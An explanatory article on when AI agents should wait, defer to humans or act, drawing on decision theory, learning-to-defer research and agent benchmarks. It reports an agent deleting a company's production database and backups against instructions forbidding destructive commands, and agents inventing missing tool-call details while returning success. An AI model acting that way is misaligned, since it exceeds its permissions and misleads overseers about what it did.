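# Postponing Decisions and Learning After Release: Designing AI Systems That Wait, Explore and Change Safely

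## What it means to postpone a decision and to learn after release

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by calling tools. It can search files, run commands, send messages or change a database, then look at the result and choose its next step. Its mistakes can therefore do more harm than a chatbot's. *Designing for Doubt* (2026), a paper on when agents should hold back, points out that a reader can notice and discard a chatbot's wrong answer, while an agent's wrong action may already have changed something outside the conversation that nobody can restore. An early mistake of this kind also limits which corrections are possible later.

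Designers of agents therefore face two questions: when an agent should postpone a decision or leave it to someone else, and how far the agent should be allowed to change through experience after release. The second question arises because many agents now keep notes from one session to the next, and researchers are working on systems that continue training while in use.

### A request to clear old records

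Suppose a company asks an agent to remove all customer records that nobody has touched for seven years from its database. The agent finds 40,000 such records. It also finds a few lines of code in an accounting program that seem to read some of them, and it cannot tell whether anyone still runs that program.

The agent can act at once. If the program is no longer in use, the job takes seconds and nobody loses anything. If the program is still in use, the company may discover the mistake at its next audit.

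It can wait for information, for instance by watching the accounting program's logs. But the company may be legally required to erase the data by a certain date, or may need the space. Waiting also helps only if useful information will arrive in the meantime. Three days of logs are unlikely to show whether a program runs once a year or is no longer used.

The AI system can hand the decision to the database administrator, who may already know the answer. But the administrator may be on leave, or may have received so many requests that day that they approve this one without reading it.

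Or the agent can delete 100 of the records and see what breaks, but this is often imprudent. If the company still needs one record in a thousand, a random sample of 100 will contain none of the needed ones about nine times in ten (0.999 to the power of 100 is roughly 0.905), and the agent will go on to delete the other 39,900 in the mistaken belief that it is safe. If the sample does contain a needed record, the trial has destroyed it. A better experiment is to hide the records for a while, so that programs can't read them but the administrator can restore them, though this can still miss a program that runs only once a year.

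In April 2026, an AI agent working for PocketOS, a company that makes rental-management software, went straight to deleting data when it hit a problem. The agent was running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 inside Cursor, a programming tool. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports the chief executive's account that the agent met a credential mismatch during a routine task in a test environment and responded by deleting a storage volume that held the live database and the backups. Its instructions ruled out destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's incident entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), whose summary is labelled as AI-generated.

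### Deferral, abstention and exploration

**Deferral** means not acting now, either by waiting for information or by passing the decision to a person or another system. The agent that watches the logs defers, and so does the agent that writes to the administrator. It matters whether an agent needs a fact or permission. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents should ask before acting, separates the two with four possible responses to a proposed action: take it, ask for approval, request a missing fact, or refuse. "Does the accounting program still run?" is a request for a fact, while "May I delete these records?" is a request for permission, which an administrator can grant without knowing whether the program still runs. The agent therefore can't infer from permission alone that deleting the records is safe. The benchmark is more useful for studying permission than missing facts, since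 a majority of its three annotators chose "ask for approval" in 71 of 156 scenarios and "request a missing fact" in only 8.

**Abstention** means declining to act on a case and taking a safe default instead. An agent that deletes the records nobody reads abstains on the doubtful ones if it leaves them in place and reports that it did so. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also counts a request for clarification as abstention. Under the narrower definition above, such a request is deferral, because the decision is still open and somebody is expected to make it.

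Their work does show how timing can spoil either one. They describe a travel agent told to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next departure. Some models cancelled first and then discovered that no suitable seat existed. They accurately reported that the rebooking had failed, but the user no longer had a flight. To measure how common such errors are, Liu and colleagues built 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair are identical except for one change that makes acting wrong, and a model gets credit only if it acts in the one version and holds back in the other. A model that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and 13 of the 17 got less than half. They submitted the work in May 2026, so newer models may do better, though the team found that skill at the tasks was largely separate from knowing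 when to stop.

**Exploration** means taking an action partly to find out what it does. Hiding the records to see who complains is exploration. Reading a log also gathers information, but it isn't exploration because the agent already knows what reading a log does.

### What counts as irreversible

An action is **irreversible** if nobody with the authority to try can undo its effects or adequately make up for them. Many harmful actions are not irreversible, because a later action, called **compensation**, can make up for most of the damage without restoring the exact prior state. A refund is the usual example, and a correction sent after a mistaken email is another.

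The definition depends on who could do the repairing, as the PocketOS case shows. A person who deleted a volume in the dashboard of Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, had 48 hours to undo it, while a program that sent the same request through the programming interface got immediate deletion with no undo, as Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog. The agent had found an access token on the user's machine and sent its request through the programming interface. PocketOS first heard that the data was beyond recovery, but Railway later restored it, as Tom's Hardware reports in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back*. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

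The deletion turned out to be reversible because Railway managed to undo it, but neither the agent nor PocketOS could have done so or counted on Railway to do it. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, use a stricter test for exact restoration. It requires that someone has recorded the prior state in full, that the actor can already write it back without another person's help, and that no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime. The PocketOS deletion fails the second condition. This test seems better for planning, because a designer can check in advance what the actor can restore, but not whether a supplier will have a spare copy.

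The choice between acting and holding back depends on whether the action can be undone, as well as on how likely it is to be wrong. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a search and an irreversible transfer of money, each with a 20% chance of being wrong. It multiplies the chance of failure by the harm that failure would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the harm is 0.01 for the search and 0.9 for the transfer (figures chosen here for illustration), the expected losses are 0.002 and 0.18, a ninetyfold difference. The paper's controller then decides whether to run the proposed action, verify it, try it in a sandbox (an isolated copy where mistakes do no damage), ask for clarification, ask for approval, or abstain. The sandbox is never an option for an irreversible commitment.

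In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, 7.0% of task runs included at least one seriously harmful failure. The share rose to 15.5% when they limited the controller to verification, so it could no longer match its response to whether an action was reversible. They assumed, rather than measured, how well each kind of check works, so the comparison supports taking reversibility into account but can't show how many accidents doing so would prevent.

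### The system's state and the world's state

People often talk about "rolling back" an agent when something goes wrong, but the phrase covers two different operations. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) separates the agent's own state from the state of the world. The agent's own state is its context (the text it is currently working from), including whatever it has gathered there, and cutting that text back to an earlier point restores it. The state of the world is everything outside the agent that its actions have changed, and it can be only partly restored. Someone can delete a newly created file, but they cannot undo a settled payment or recover unique data that nobody backed up.

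Their claim that an agent's own state can always be restored holds for the context. If the agent also keeps files of notes or retrains itself, its earlier state can be restored only if somebody saved a **checkpoint**, a copy of that state. Restoring a checkpoint is usually easy, which can mislead people about how much has been undone. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, lets users rewind a session to an earlier checkpoint, which also undoes the agent's direct edits to files. Anthropic warns in the documentation that rewinding does not undo changes the agent made by running commands on the command line. After such a rewind, the conversation no longer shows those commands, but their changes to the files remain.

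Such a mismatch can do further harm. An agent that returns to a point before it sent a payment has no record of the payment in its context, and may well send it again. Carelessly restoring the world to an earlier state can also do harm. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on a small database in which an agent had created a table and another user had since added a row to it. Removing the table returned the database to its exact state before the agent acted, but also erased the other user's row. Restoring a file or deleting a message also doesn't change what people have already read.

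Zhai and colleagues conclude that how far an agent can adapt to a change of plan depends on how much of what it has done can still be reversed. The proof is a few lines long and follows almost directly from their definitions. In practice, a more capable model still can't unsend an email, so beyond a certain point the improvement has to come from the tools and the order of the steps. However, irreversible actions seem to be a small fraction of what agents do, according to *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, Digital Watch's summary of a study by Anthropic.

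### State, action, reward and policy

Much of the theory about waiting and trying things out comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies learning by trial and error. At each step, the system is in a **state**, which consists of the parts of its situation that matter for what comes next. It takes an **action**, the surroundings respond with a new state and a **reward**, a number that scores the immediate result, and the cycle repeats. The system's **policy** is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state, written π(a|s), the probability of taking action *a* in state *s*. The system learns by changing its policy to increase the total reward over the long run, which can mean accepting a poor reward now to get better ones later.

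In the database case, the state includes the records, the programs that read them and the work already done. Suppose the designer gives a reward of +1 for each stale record deleted, −1,000 for each needed record lost and 0 for leaving a record alone. If the chance that the company still needs a given record is *p*, the average reward for deleting it is (1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*, or 1 − 1,001*p*. Deleting the record is therefore better than leaving it alone only when *p* is below about one in a thousand. By choosing these rewards, the designer has set how sure the agent must be before it deletes a record, perhaps without meaning to. If the designer forgot the penalty, the agent's best policy would be to delete everything.

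Real agents differ from this picture in that they seldom see the whole state, and their reward may come late or never. For example, whether the accounting program still runs is part of the state, but the agent has to guess this from what it has read so far. A lost record may cause the company no trouble until the audit, and by then nobody connects it with the clean-up.

The same loop explains why anyone would let a system explore. Suppose the agent can spot dead records by their dates and is right 95 times in 100. Tracing which programs refer to the records might be better, but the agent has never tried it. If its policy is always to use the method with the best results so far, which reinforcement learning calls *exploitation*, the agent will never learn whether tracing is better. Exploration gives up some reward now in exchange for knowledge. That is reasonable in a simulator, where a bad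 trial does no lasting harm, but in a company's live database a bad trial may be irreversible.

### How experience changes what a system does

**Deployment-time learning** is any change in a system's behaviour caused by its experience after release. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) calls this "continual learning" and distinguishes three places that can hold what a system has learned. The current context holds it for one session, as when a user corrects a chatbot and the correction lasts until the conversation ends. A **memory store**, meaning files or a database that the agent writes to and reads from in later sessions, keeps it after the session ends. The **weights**, the neural network's numerical parameters, hold it when further training after release changes them, though developers normally fix them at release.

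The agent in the database case could become less cautious without any change to its weights. Suppose that for three months it asks the administrator about every batch of records that another program might read, and the administrator approves thirty batches in a row, all of them harmless. The agent writes in its memory store that the administrator always approves. In the fourth month it reads the note, skips the question and deletes the records that the accounting program needs. Nobody decided that it should stop asking. It stopped because of a note that was true but omitted that all thirty cases were easy. A single angry complaint could have the opposite effect, making the agent ask about everything until the administrator stops reading its questions.

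The agent's choices also affect what it learns, because they determine what experience it gets. If the agent hides records before deleting them, it finds out within weeks which programs report errors. If it deletes them straight away, the evidence arrives months later or not at all. If it hands every doubtful case to the administrator, it learns the administrator's answers, along with any bad habits in them. If it abstains on every doubtful case without asking anyone, it stays as unsure about those cases as it was at release. A designer who restricts or expands what a system may try therefore also restricts or expands what it can learn.

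This becomes harder to oversee when the system chooses its own next input, and Pacchiardi and colleagues want tests to allow for that possibility. They list the gradual erosion of safeguards as one way learning after release can go wrong, and point out that current testing before release treats the system as if it won't change afterwards. An agent might pass every test of when to ask for help and follow a different rule six months later.

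## Deciding whether waiting is worth its cost

An agent that doesn't know whether a company still needs its old records may be able to find out by tomorrow. Whether it should wait depends on how much the answer could improve the decision and how much would be lost by waiting. Economists worked out how to compare the two in the 1970s, while studying land that couldn't be restored once it was built on.

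### Option value

Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), considered irreversible land development whose consequences become clearer with time. The usual cost-benefit method compares the average benefits of developing and preserving the land, and picks the larger. This undervalues preservation because it ignores the owner's option to develop the land later, when more is known. Arrow and Fisher called the missing value **quasi-option value**.

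The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a manual on cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of an owner deciding whether to keep or clear a forest. If the forest turns out to be valuable, an owner who has waited gets 320 by keeping it and 140 by clearing it. If not, keeping it yields 60 and clearing it still yields 140. The owner who waited can keep the forest in the first case and clear it in the second, while an owner who commits today has to make one choice for both.

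In general, the net gain from waiting is

E[max *v*(*a*, θ)] − max E[*v*(*a*, θ)] − *c*

where θ is the unknown fact, *v*(*a*, θ) is what action *a* is worth if θ is true, E is the average weighted by probability, each maximum is over the available actions, and *c* is the cost of delay. The first term is the value of choosing after the answer arrives, and the second is the value of the best choice now. The first can never be smaller than the second, as Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, derives from a standard inequality. Someone who knows the answer can always do what they would have done without it. The result doesn't require any dislike of risk, so even a decision-maker who cares only about averages can gain by waiting.

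Claude Henry published the same idea in 1974, predicting that people who expect better information later will commit themselves less today. Rauchs and Willinger found strong support for this prediction in an experiment with investment choices (*Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, 1996).

Dixit and Pindyck later applied similar reasoning to companies in their book *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm that could build a factory holds something like a stock option, because it may pay a known price for an uncertain income but doesn't have to. Building the factory uses up the option, so Dixit and Pindyck count the option's value as part of the cost of building. The amounts can be large. In the simulations of *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982), the rule "invest if benefits exceed costs" left out a significant option value even with realistic figures. (The off-switch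 game, a model of when a machine should let a person turn it off, also rests on the value of information that has yet to arrive.)

### The database calculation

Suppose deleting the old customer records is worth 10,000 dollars to the company if nobody needs them and costs it 40,000 if somebody does. The agent estimates a 5% chance that somebody needs them. The company's list of running programs comes out tomorrow and will settle the question, and waiting a day costs 200 dollars.

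| Choice | Nobody needs the records (95%) | Somebody needs them (5%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete now | 10,000 | −40,000 | 7,500 |
| Never delete | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait a day for a certain answer | 9,800 | −200 | 9,300 |
| Wait a day for an answer that detects need 80% of the time | 9,800 | −8,200 | 8,900 |

Deleting now is worth 7,500, and waiting is worth 1,800 more. The answer prevents a loss of 40,000 one time in twenty, which is worth 2,000 on average, and the delay costs 200. If *p* is the chance that somebody needs the records, waiting beats immediate deletion by 40,000*p* − 200, so waiting is better when *p* is above 0.5%. The agent should delete without waiting only if it is more than 99.5% sure that nobody needs the records, and reading a few lines of old code is unlikely to justify that much confidence.

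If the chance that the records will be needed is above 20%, the better choice without further information is to keep them. The agent then waits in the hope of learning that deletion is safe, and waiting remains worthwhile until that chance reaches 98%.

Real answers are less reliable. If the list leaves out a fifth of the programs that need the records, the agent will still delete the records in a fifth of the cases where they are needed. Waiting is then worth 8,900, and the break-even chance of need rises only to about 0.6%. False alarms can weaken the case for waiting more. If the list also wrongly shows a need in 10% of the cases where there is none, the agent keeps records it could safely have deleted and loses another 950 on average, so waiting is worth 7,950. At a false-alarm rate of about 15%, waiting is no better than deleting now.

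Economists use "option value" for two different quantities, and a designer who confuses them could build an agent that waits too long. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) separates them. Quasi-option value is the value of the information to someone who has already decided to wait, which is 2,000 in the database case. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the net amount that the chance to wait adds to the best now-or-never choice, which is 1,800. If a day's delay cost 2,500, the quasi-option value would still be 2,000, but the net value would be zero because the agent should delete the records at once. Fisher had argued that the two were equivalent, and the OECD uses the name "quasi-option value" for the net figure. The net figure is the one to use when deciding whether to wait.

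A poor estimate of the harm can matter more than any of this. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues (2002), in which option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about the forest's value. In the database case, if losing needed records would cost 400,000 rather than 40,000, the break-even chance that the records will be needed falls from 0.5% to 0.05%.

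### What the result depends on

First, waiting helps only if the answer arrives. The list in the example is certain to arrive, but an agent that watches a log may see nothing. With the figures above, a day of watching is worth 2,000 multiplied by the chance that a program that needs the records would run that day, so it covers its cost of 200 only if that chance is at least 10%. Watching the log is worthwhile for a program that runs weekly, but not for one that runs monthly.

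The choice must also still be available when the answer arrives. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the agent will lose the opportunity to delete the records overnight, perhaps because the company is about to freeze all changes to the database. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 9,500 − 200 = 7,400, slightly less than deleting now. A machine can also lose its options by running out of power while it waits. In July 2026, some driverless Waymo taxis sat in holiday traffic for so long that their batteries ran out (Clark, 2026, *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*).

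Finally, the delay must not do irreversible harm of its own. In the OECD's climate policy example, a government that postpones emission cuts avoids spending money it can't get back, but the warming in the meantime may also be irreversible. An agent that suspects someone has stolen an access token has a similar problem. Cancelling the token may interrupt a customer's service, but waiting would give a thief more time to copy data.

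### When acting now is better

Irreversibility makes an action less attractive, but the action's benefits may still exceed its costs. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) stress this in *Quasi-Option Value*, in a reply to a critic. Arrow and Fisher never claimed that irreversible actions are always wrong.

A deadline can make waiting the worse choice. If the company must erase the records today or pay a fine of 3,000, waiting is worth only 6,300 and the agent should delete them now. Rising costs can do the same more gradually. If delay costs 200 on the first day, 400 on the second, 800 on the third and so on, three days cost 1,400 and four cost 3,000. Since a certain answer is worth 2,000, the agent should wait three days for it but not four.

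Sometimes only acting can reveal the answer. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the coast of California, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. This strengthens the case for doing some of the work early. Charlier argues in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* that the case for waiting can disappear if the information comes only from an irreversible commitment. How strong the case for acting early is depends largely on the size of the commitment required, and a few exploratory wells are a much smaller commitment than a whole oil field.

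Fisher and Hanemann doubt that such cases are typical. The main uncertainty is usually about what a development would destroy, and biologists can study the plants in a forest without clearing it. The same is probably true of most work that agents do. For example, an agent can search the company's code for references to the records without deleting any records.

### When doing nothing causes harm

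The table above gives "never delete" a value of zero, which assumes that nothing can go wrong when an agent holds back. This assumption can fail badly for a machine in traffic. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to roughly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its taxis to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that when a car's software is uncertain how to proceed, it requests guidance from remote staff, who advise it without taking control. The car then normally drives on.

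The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But so many of them sent confirmation requests at once that some answers came late, which added to the congestion. Videos showed taxis stuck at intersections with their hazard lights on, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), and Waymo suspended the service until the next day.

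Stopping to ask is probably a good rule for one confused car on an ordinary day. But during the blackout, each car's wait depended on how many others were asking. If, say, the staff can answer 20 questions a minute and 200 arrive together, the last car waits ten minutes. The harm done by each stopped car also depended on the others, because some taxis were blocking other taxis. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society warned that such gridlock may be hard to clear if the system treats every car as independent. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

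As the blackout continued, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park so that it could return them to their depots in waves, Smart Cities Dive reports. A parked car makes no more progress than one stopped in an intersection, but it does much less harm. Similarly, a software agent that halts halfway through moving a database may leave it locked, with some records in the old system and the rest in the new one. Designers therefore need to choose a state for the agent to wait in, and it may need to take several more actions to get there.

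### Giving a wait an end

Before an agent starts to wait, its designer should decide when the wait will expire, what the agent will do then, and who will be told.

The cost of delay limits how long the agent should wait. In the database case, no answer is worth more than 2,000 and each day of delay costs 200, so the agent should never plan to wait longer than ten days. The limit should often be shorter, because another day's wait is worthwhile only if the answer has at least a 10% chance of arriving that day. If the list was due on Tuesday and hasn't come by Thursday, the agent should lower its estimate of that chance instead of repeatedly extending the wait. It also has to stop waiting early enough to finish the job before any outside deadline. A separate scheduling program should run the timer, because an agent whose session has ended can't act when the time runs out.

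The default is harder to choose. On the figures above, an agent that has heard nothing should delete the records, because 7,500 is still better than nothing. But that conclusion depends on the 5% estimate, and deletion becomes the worse choice if the true chance of need is above 20%. Silence may also suggest that the records are more likely to be needed. For instance, the list could be late because two departments disagree about whether the accounting program is still in use. Hiding the records instead uses some storage but does much less damage if the estimate is wrong. An irreversible default seems reasonable only if someone with authority over the records agreed to it in advance, perhaps because the law sets a date for erasing them. Without that agreement, the agent could end up deleting records because nobody read its email.

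Before the wait ends, the agent should notify someone who can still change the outcome. In the database case, it could write to the administrator when the wait begins and again a day before it ends, or to a named deputy if the administrator is away. Each message should explain what the agent is waiting for, when it will stop waiting, what it will do then and how to prevent it. Whether the agent should ask the administrator to decide instead is a separate question that depends partly on how much effort answering takes and how often the answer is right. After the deadline, the agent should report what it did, so that nobody assumes the records are gone when they are only hidden.

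A company that runs many agents also needs to know how many are waiting at once. It can alert an operator when that number reaches a set limit, before the people who answer the agents' questions fall behind.

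## Setting the point at which a decision goes to someone else

The administrator who can say whether the company still needs the old records has limited time and sometimes gets the answer wrong. The agent would use up that time by asking about everything, but it has to ask sometimes to avoid mistakes the administrator would catch. The designer has to choose how doubtful a case must be before the agent hands it over.

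### Chow's rule

In 1970, C. K. Chow published the basic rule for pattern-recognition machines that can either classify an input or reject it. The machine should hand over a case when the expected loss from acting on it exceeds the loss from handing it over.

Suppose an error costs *L*, and the machine has a chance *p* of making one on this case. Acting then loses *pL* on average. Handing over costs *c* for the reviewer's time, plus *qL* because the reviewer also errs, with probability *q*. The machine should hand over when

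*pL* > *c* + *qL*, or equivalently *p* > *c*/*L* + *q*.

If an error costs 100, a review costs 5 and the reviewer errs 2% of the time, the threshold is 5/100 + 0.02, or 7%. A case with a 10% chance of error loses 10 on average if the machine acts and 7 if it hands over. At a 4% chance of error, acting loses only 4 and a review would be a waste. (Chow's own version has one fixed cost of rejection, which here is the 7.)

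The threshold depends heavily on the cost of an error. If an error costs 10,000, the threshold falls to 2.05%, barely above the reviewer's own error rate. For very harmful mistakes, the cost of a review therefore hardly matters, and the main concern is whether the reviewer is more reliable than the machine. If an error costs only 5, a review that also costs 5 is never justified, however uncertain the machine is. A single instruction such as "ask when you are less than 90% sure" will therefore produce too many questions about searches and too few about deletions.

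The rule compares only two choices. An agent that can also leave the records alone should work out the loss from doing so and pick whichever of the three options has the smallest loss.

### When the stated confidence is wrong

The machine has to estimate *p*. Its estimates are **calibrated** if they match how often it is right. For example, a calibrated machine is right in 95% of the cases where it reports 95% confidence.

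Suppose the machine is overconfident and gets only 85% of those cases right. Its stated confidence implies an expected loss of 5, which is below 7, so it acts. It actually loses an average of 15 per case, when handing over would have cost 7. Across a thousand such cases, the company loses an extra 8,000, and no reviewer sees any of them. Underconfidence is usually cheaper. A machine that reports 90% confidence when it is right 97% of the time hands over at a cost of 7, when acting would have cost an average of 3.

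A designer can correct for this by collecting cases with known answers, grouping them by stated confidence and measuring the error rate in each group. The designer then applies the 7% threshold to the measured rate. In the example, the designer would learn that "95%" means a 15% chance of error and would send all those cases to the reviewer. This works as long as the machine is less confident on the cases it gets wrong more often. If its confidence is unrelated to its errors, no threshold can pick out the cases that need review.

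Calibration is harder to check after release, because the operator often learns the right answer only for cases that went to a reviewer. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can mislead a system that learns from its reviews. A system that is right 80% of the time at some confidence level has about a one in ten chance of getting all ten of its first cases right. If it is then treated as reliable at that level, it stops handing those cases over and never receives the evidence that would correct the mistake. The paper's algorithm instead uses the lowest accuracy that is plausible given the results so far, so it hands over more cases while it has few results. A simpler precaution is to send a small random share of the confident cases for review.

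### Training the predictor and the hand-over rule together

If we use a single error rate for the reviewer, we assume that the reviewer is equally good at everything. Suppose half of a company's invoices are handwritten and half are in a foreign language. The clerk misreads 2% of the handwritten ones and 20% of the foreign ones, while a machine trained for overall accuracy misreads 10% of each.

| Arrangement | Handwritten | Foreign | Average error |
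|---|---|---|---|
| Machine reads everything | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Clerk reads everything | 2% | 20% | 11% |
| Clerk reads the handwritten ones, machine the rest | 2% | 10% | 6% |
| The same, with a machine that specialises in foreign invoices | 2% | 5% | 3.5% |

The machine's confidence doesn't show how best to divide the work, because it is the same for both kinds of invoice. The specialised machine would also score badly on an ordinary test. If it misreads 30% of handwritten invoices, its overall error rate is 17.5%, but those mistakes do no harm if the clerk reads the handwritten ones.

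**Learning to defer**, which David Madras and colleagues proposed in 2018, trains the predictor and the hand-over rule together to find such divisions. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, set out the standard objective. For an input *x*, the predictor gives an answer *h*(*x*), the human would answer *m*, and the correct answer is *y*. The hand-over rule *r*(*x*) is 1 if the case goes to the human and 0 if the machine keeps it. Training tries to minimise the average of

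(1 − *r*(*x*)) · 1[*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*] + *r*(*x*) · 1[*m* ≠ *y*]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. This counts the machine's mistakes on the cases it keeps and the human's mistakes on the rest. The machine's mistakes on cases it hands over don't count, which is why it can afford to specialise. The best rule hands over a case when the human's chance of being right is at least as high as the machine's. A designer can add a fee for each review, as in Chow's rule.

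A computer can't easily minimise a count of mistakes, because a small change to a neural network usually leaves the count unchanged and gives the training process no direction to follow. In 2020 Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag found a smooth substitute. The network treats "hand over" as one more possible answer and assigns a probability to each. The loss for one training example is

−log P(correct answer) − 1[*m* = *y*] · log P(hand over).

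The first term raises the probability of the correct answer, and the second raises the probability of handing over, but only on examples that the human got right. With enough data and a flexible enough network, minimising this loss also gives the best predictor and hand-over rule under the original count.

The method needs both the human's answer and the correct answer for every training example. With several experts, each would normally have to answer every example. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of answers needed by keeping a set of hand-over rules that still fit the results, and consulting an expert mainly on examples where those rules give different decisions. It matched the standard method's accuracy with less than 40% of the expert queries. The main version keeps the predictor fixed and trains only the hand-over rule, which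 suits a company that rents a language model and can't retrain it. But a fixed predictor can't specialise, so in the invoice example the company's error rate would be 6% instead of 3.5%.

An expert's accuracy can also depend on what the system sends along with the question. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) train a system to choose both an expert and what extra information to send. They found that a natural training method, which multiplies a loss for one choice by a loss for the other, can pick the wrong expert. In their example, one expert carries a penalty of 0.10 without extra information and 0.90 with it, while another carries a penalty of 0.20 either way. The system should use the first expert and send nothing extra, but this method favours the second because it counts the 0.90 against the first expert, even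 though the system should never use that option. In the database case, the agent may get a better answer from the administrator by attaching the lines of code that led it to ask.

### Reviewers who tire and answers that need correcting

Standard learning to defer also assumes that an expert's reliability stays constant through the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity (the share of healthy cases correctly cleared) fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. If the error rate of the reviewer in the first example rises from 2% to 10% during a shift, the hand-over threshold should rise from 7% to 15%. If it stays at 7%, the system keeps sending the reviewer cases that the machine should now handle itself.

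Mou and colleagues therefore give the hand-over rule a record of whether the reviewer's recent answers were right. A recurrent network, a neural network that carries memory along a sequence, uses this record to estimate when the reviewer is becoming less reliable. The method beat standard learning to defer on ordinary images, chest X-rays and hate speech. The reviewers were simulated, though in the image test their accuracy followed the accuracy curves of real annotators. In practice, somebody has to check the reviewer's answers, and the system gets information about the reviewer only from the cases it hands over, so once it stops handing over cases, it may not detect that the reviewer has become reliable again.

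Some experts make predictable mistakes that a machine can correct. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather model that tracks daily changes well but always forecasts too high. Suppose the model's average squared error is 10, of which 9 comes from being three degrees too warm, and consulting it adds a fee of 2. The total is 12, so a system whose own forecast has a squared error of 4 does better without the model. Subtracting three degrees from the model's forecast lowers its error to 1 and the total to 3, which makes the model worth consulting.

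The system has to learn how to correct an expert's answers while it decides whether to keep buying them. Its first corrections are poor, which makes a useful expert seem not worth the fee, and the corrections don't improve if it stops buying. Montreuil and colleagues' algorithm allows for the part of the loss that may come from an unfinished correction, and keeps buying while the expert could still prove worthwhile. On four streams of test data, its total loss, including fees, was lower than that of seven methods that used the experts' answers unchanged. However, the algorithm needs numerical answers and must see the true outcome after every round. A weather forecaster sees the outcome the next day, but a database agent may wait a year to learn whether the administrator was right to approve a deletion.

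### Whether language-model agents know when to ask

Most language-model agents have no hand-over rule trained on a particular reviewer. A designer can instead ask the model how sure it is, or have it answer the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. Saketos and colleagues warn that agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer. A model that misreads an instruction the same way every time will give consistent but wrong answers.

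Confidence is also harder to check for an agent than for a model that answers single questions. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has agents report their uncertainty at every step, but each task is labeled only as a success or failure, which doesn't show which step went wrong. Small chances of error also add up, so an agent that is right 98% of the time at each of 20 steps finishes without an error only about 67% of the time, if its errors are independent. Chow's rule requires the probability that the next action is wrong, so a designer should not use confidence in the whole task to decide whether to hand off a single deletion.

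*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) reports that language models often settle on one reading of an unclear request and give a confidently wrong answer. Prompting was not enough to fix this, because the models then asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

Li and colleagues instead trained models with two rewards. One scores each question by how much the user's reply raises the probability that a separate, fixed model assigns to the correct answer. If someone tells an agent to delete "old" records, "How many years counts as old?" would score well and "Can you tell me more?" would not. The other reward depends on whether the request was ambiguous, so that the model also learns when not to ask. This training needs examples with known answers and ambiguity labels, which a company may not have for its own work.

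Earlier benchmarks reviewed by Liu and colleagues found similar problems. In ClarifyMT-Bench, ten language models asked clarifying questions too rarely and did worse as conversations grew longer. In Noisy-ToolBench, agents tended to make up missing details of a tool call instead of asking for them. Asking after a tool call has failed, as in an example from *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), is fine for a search, but a deletion with an invented cut-off date removes the wrong records and still returns a success message.

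Whether an agent asks also depends on its harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. *AM-Bench* (2026) studies unclear tasks across both models and harnesses. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some evidence from everyday use, covering 500,000 Claude Code sessions. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it.

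Anthropic takes this as a sign that the agent has some sense of its own uncertainty, but cautions that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Complex tasks also offer more occasions to ask, so the number of questions could rise even if the agent could not judge its own reliability. The agent most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and less often to clarify a vague request (13%) or seek approval (11%). Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), some of which the agent could presumably have asked for.

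The same study found that only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, in a sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. If an agent could reliably recognise those actions, it could ask about every one and still raise only eight questions per thousand calls. But if irreversible actions were spread randomly across calls, a job of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one.

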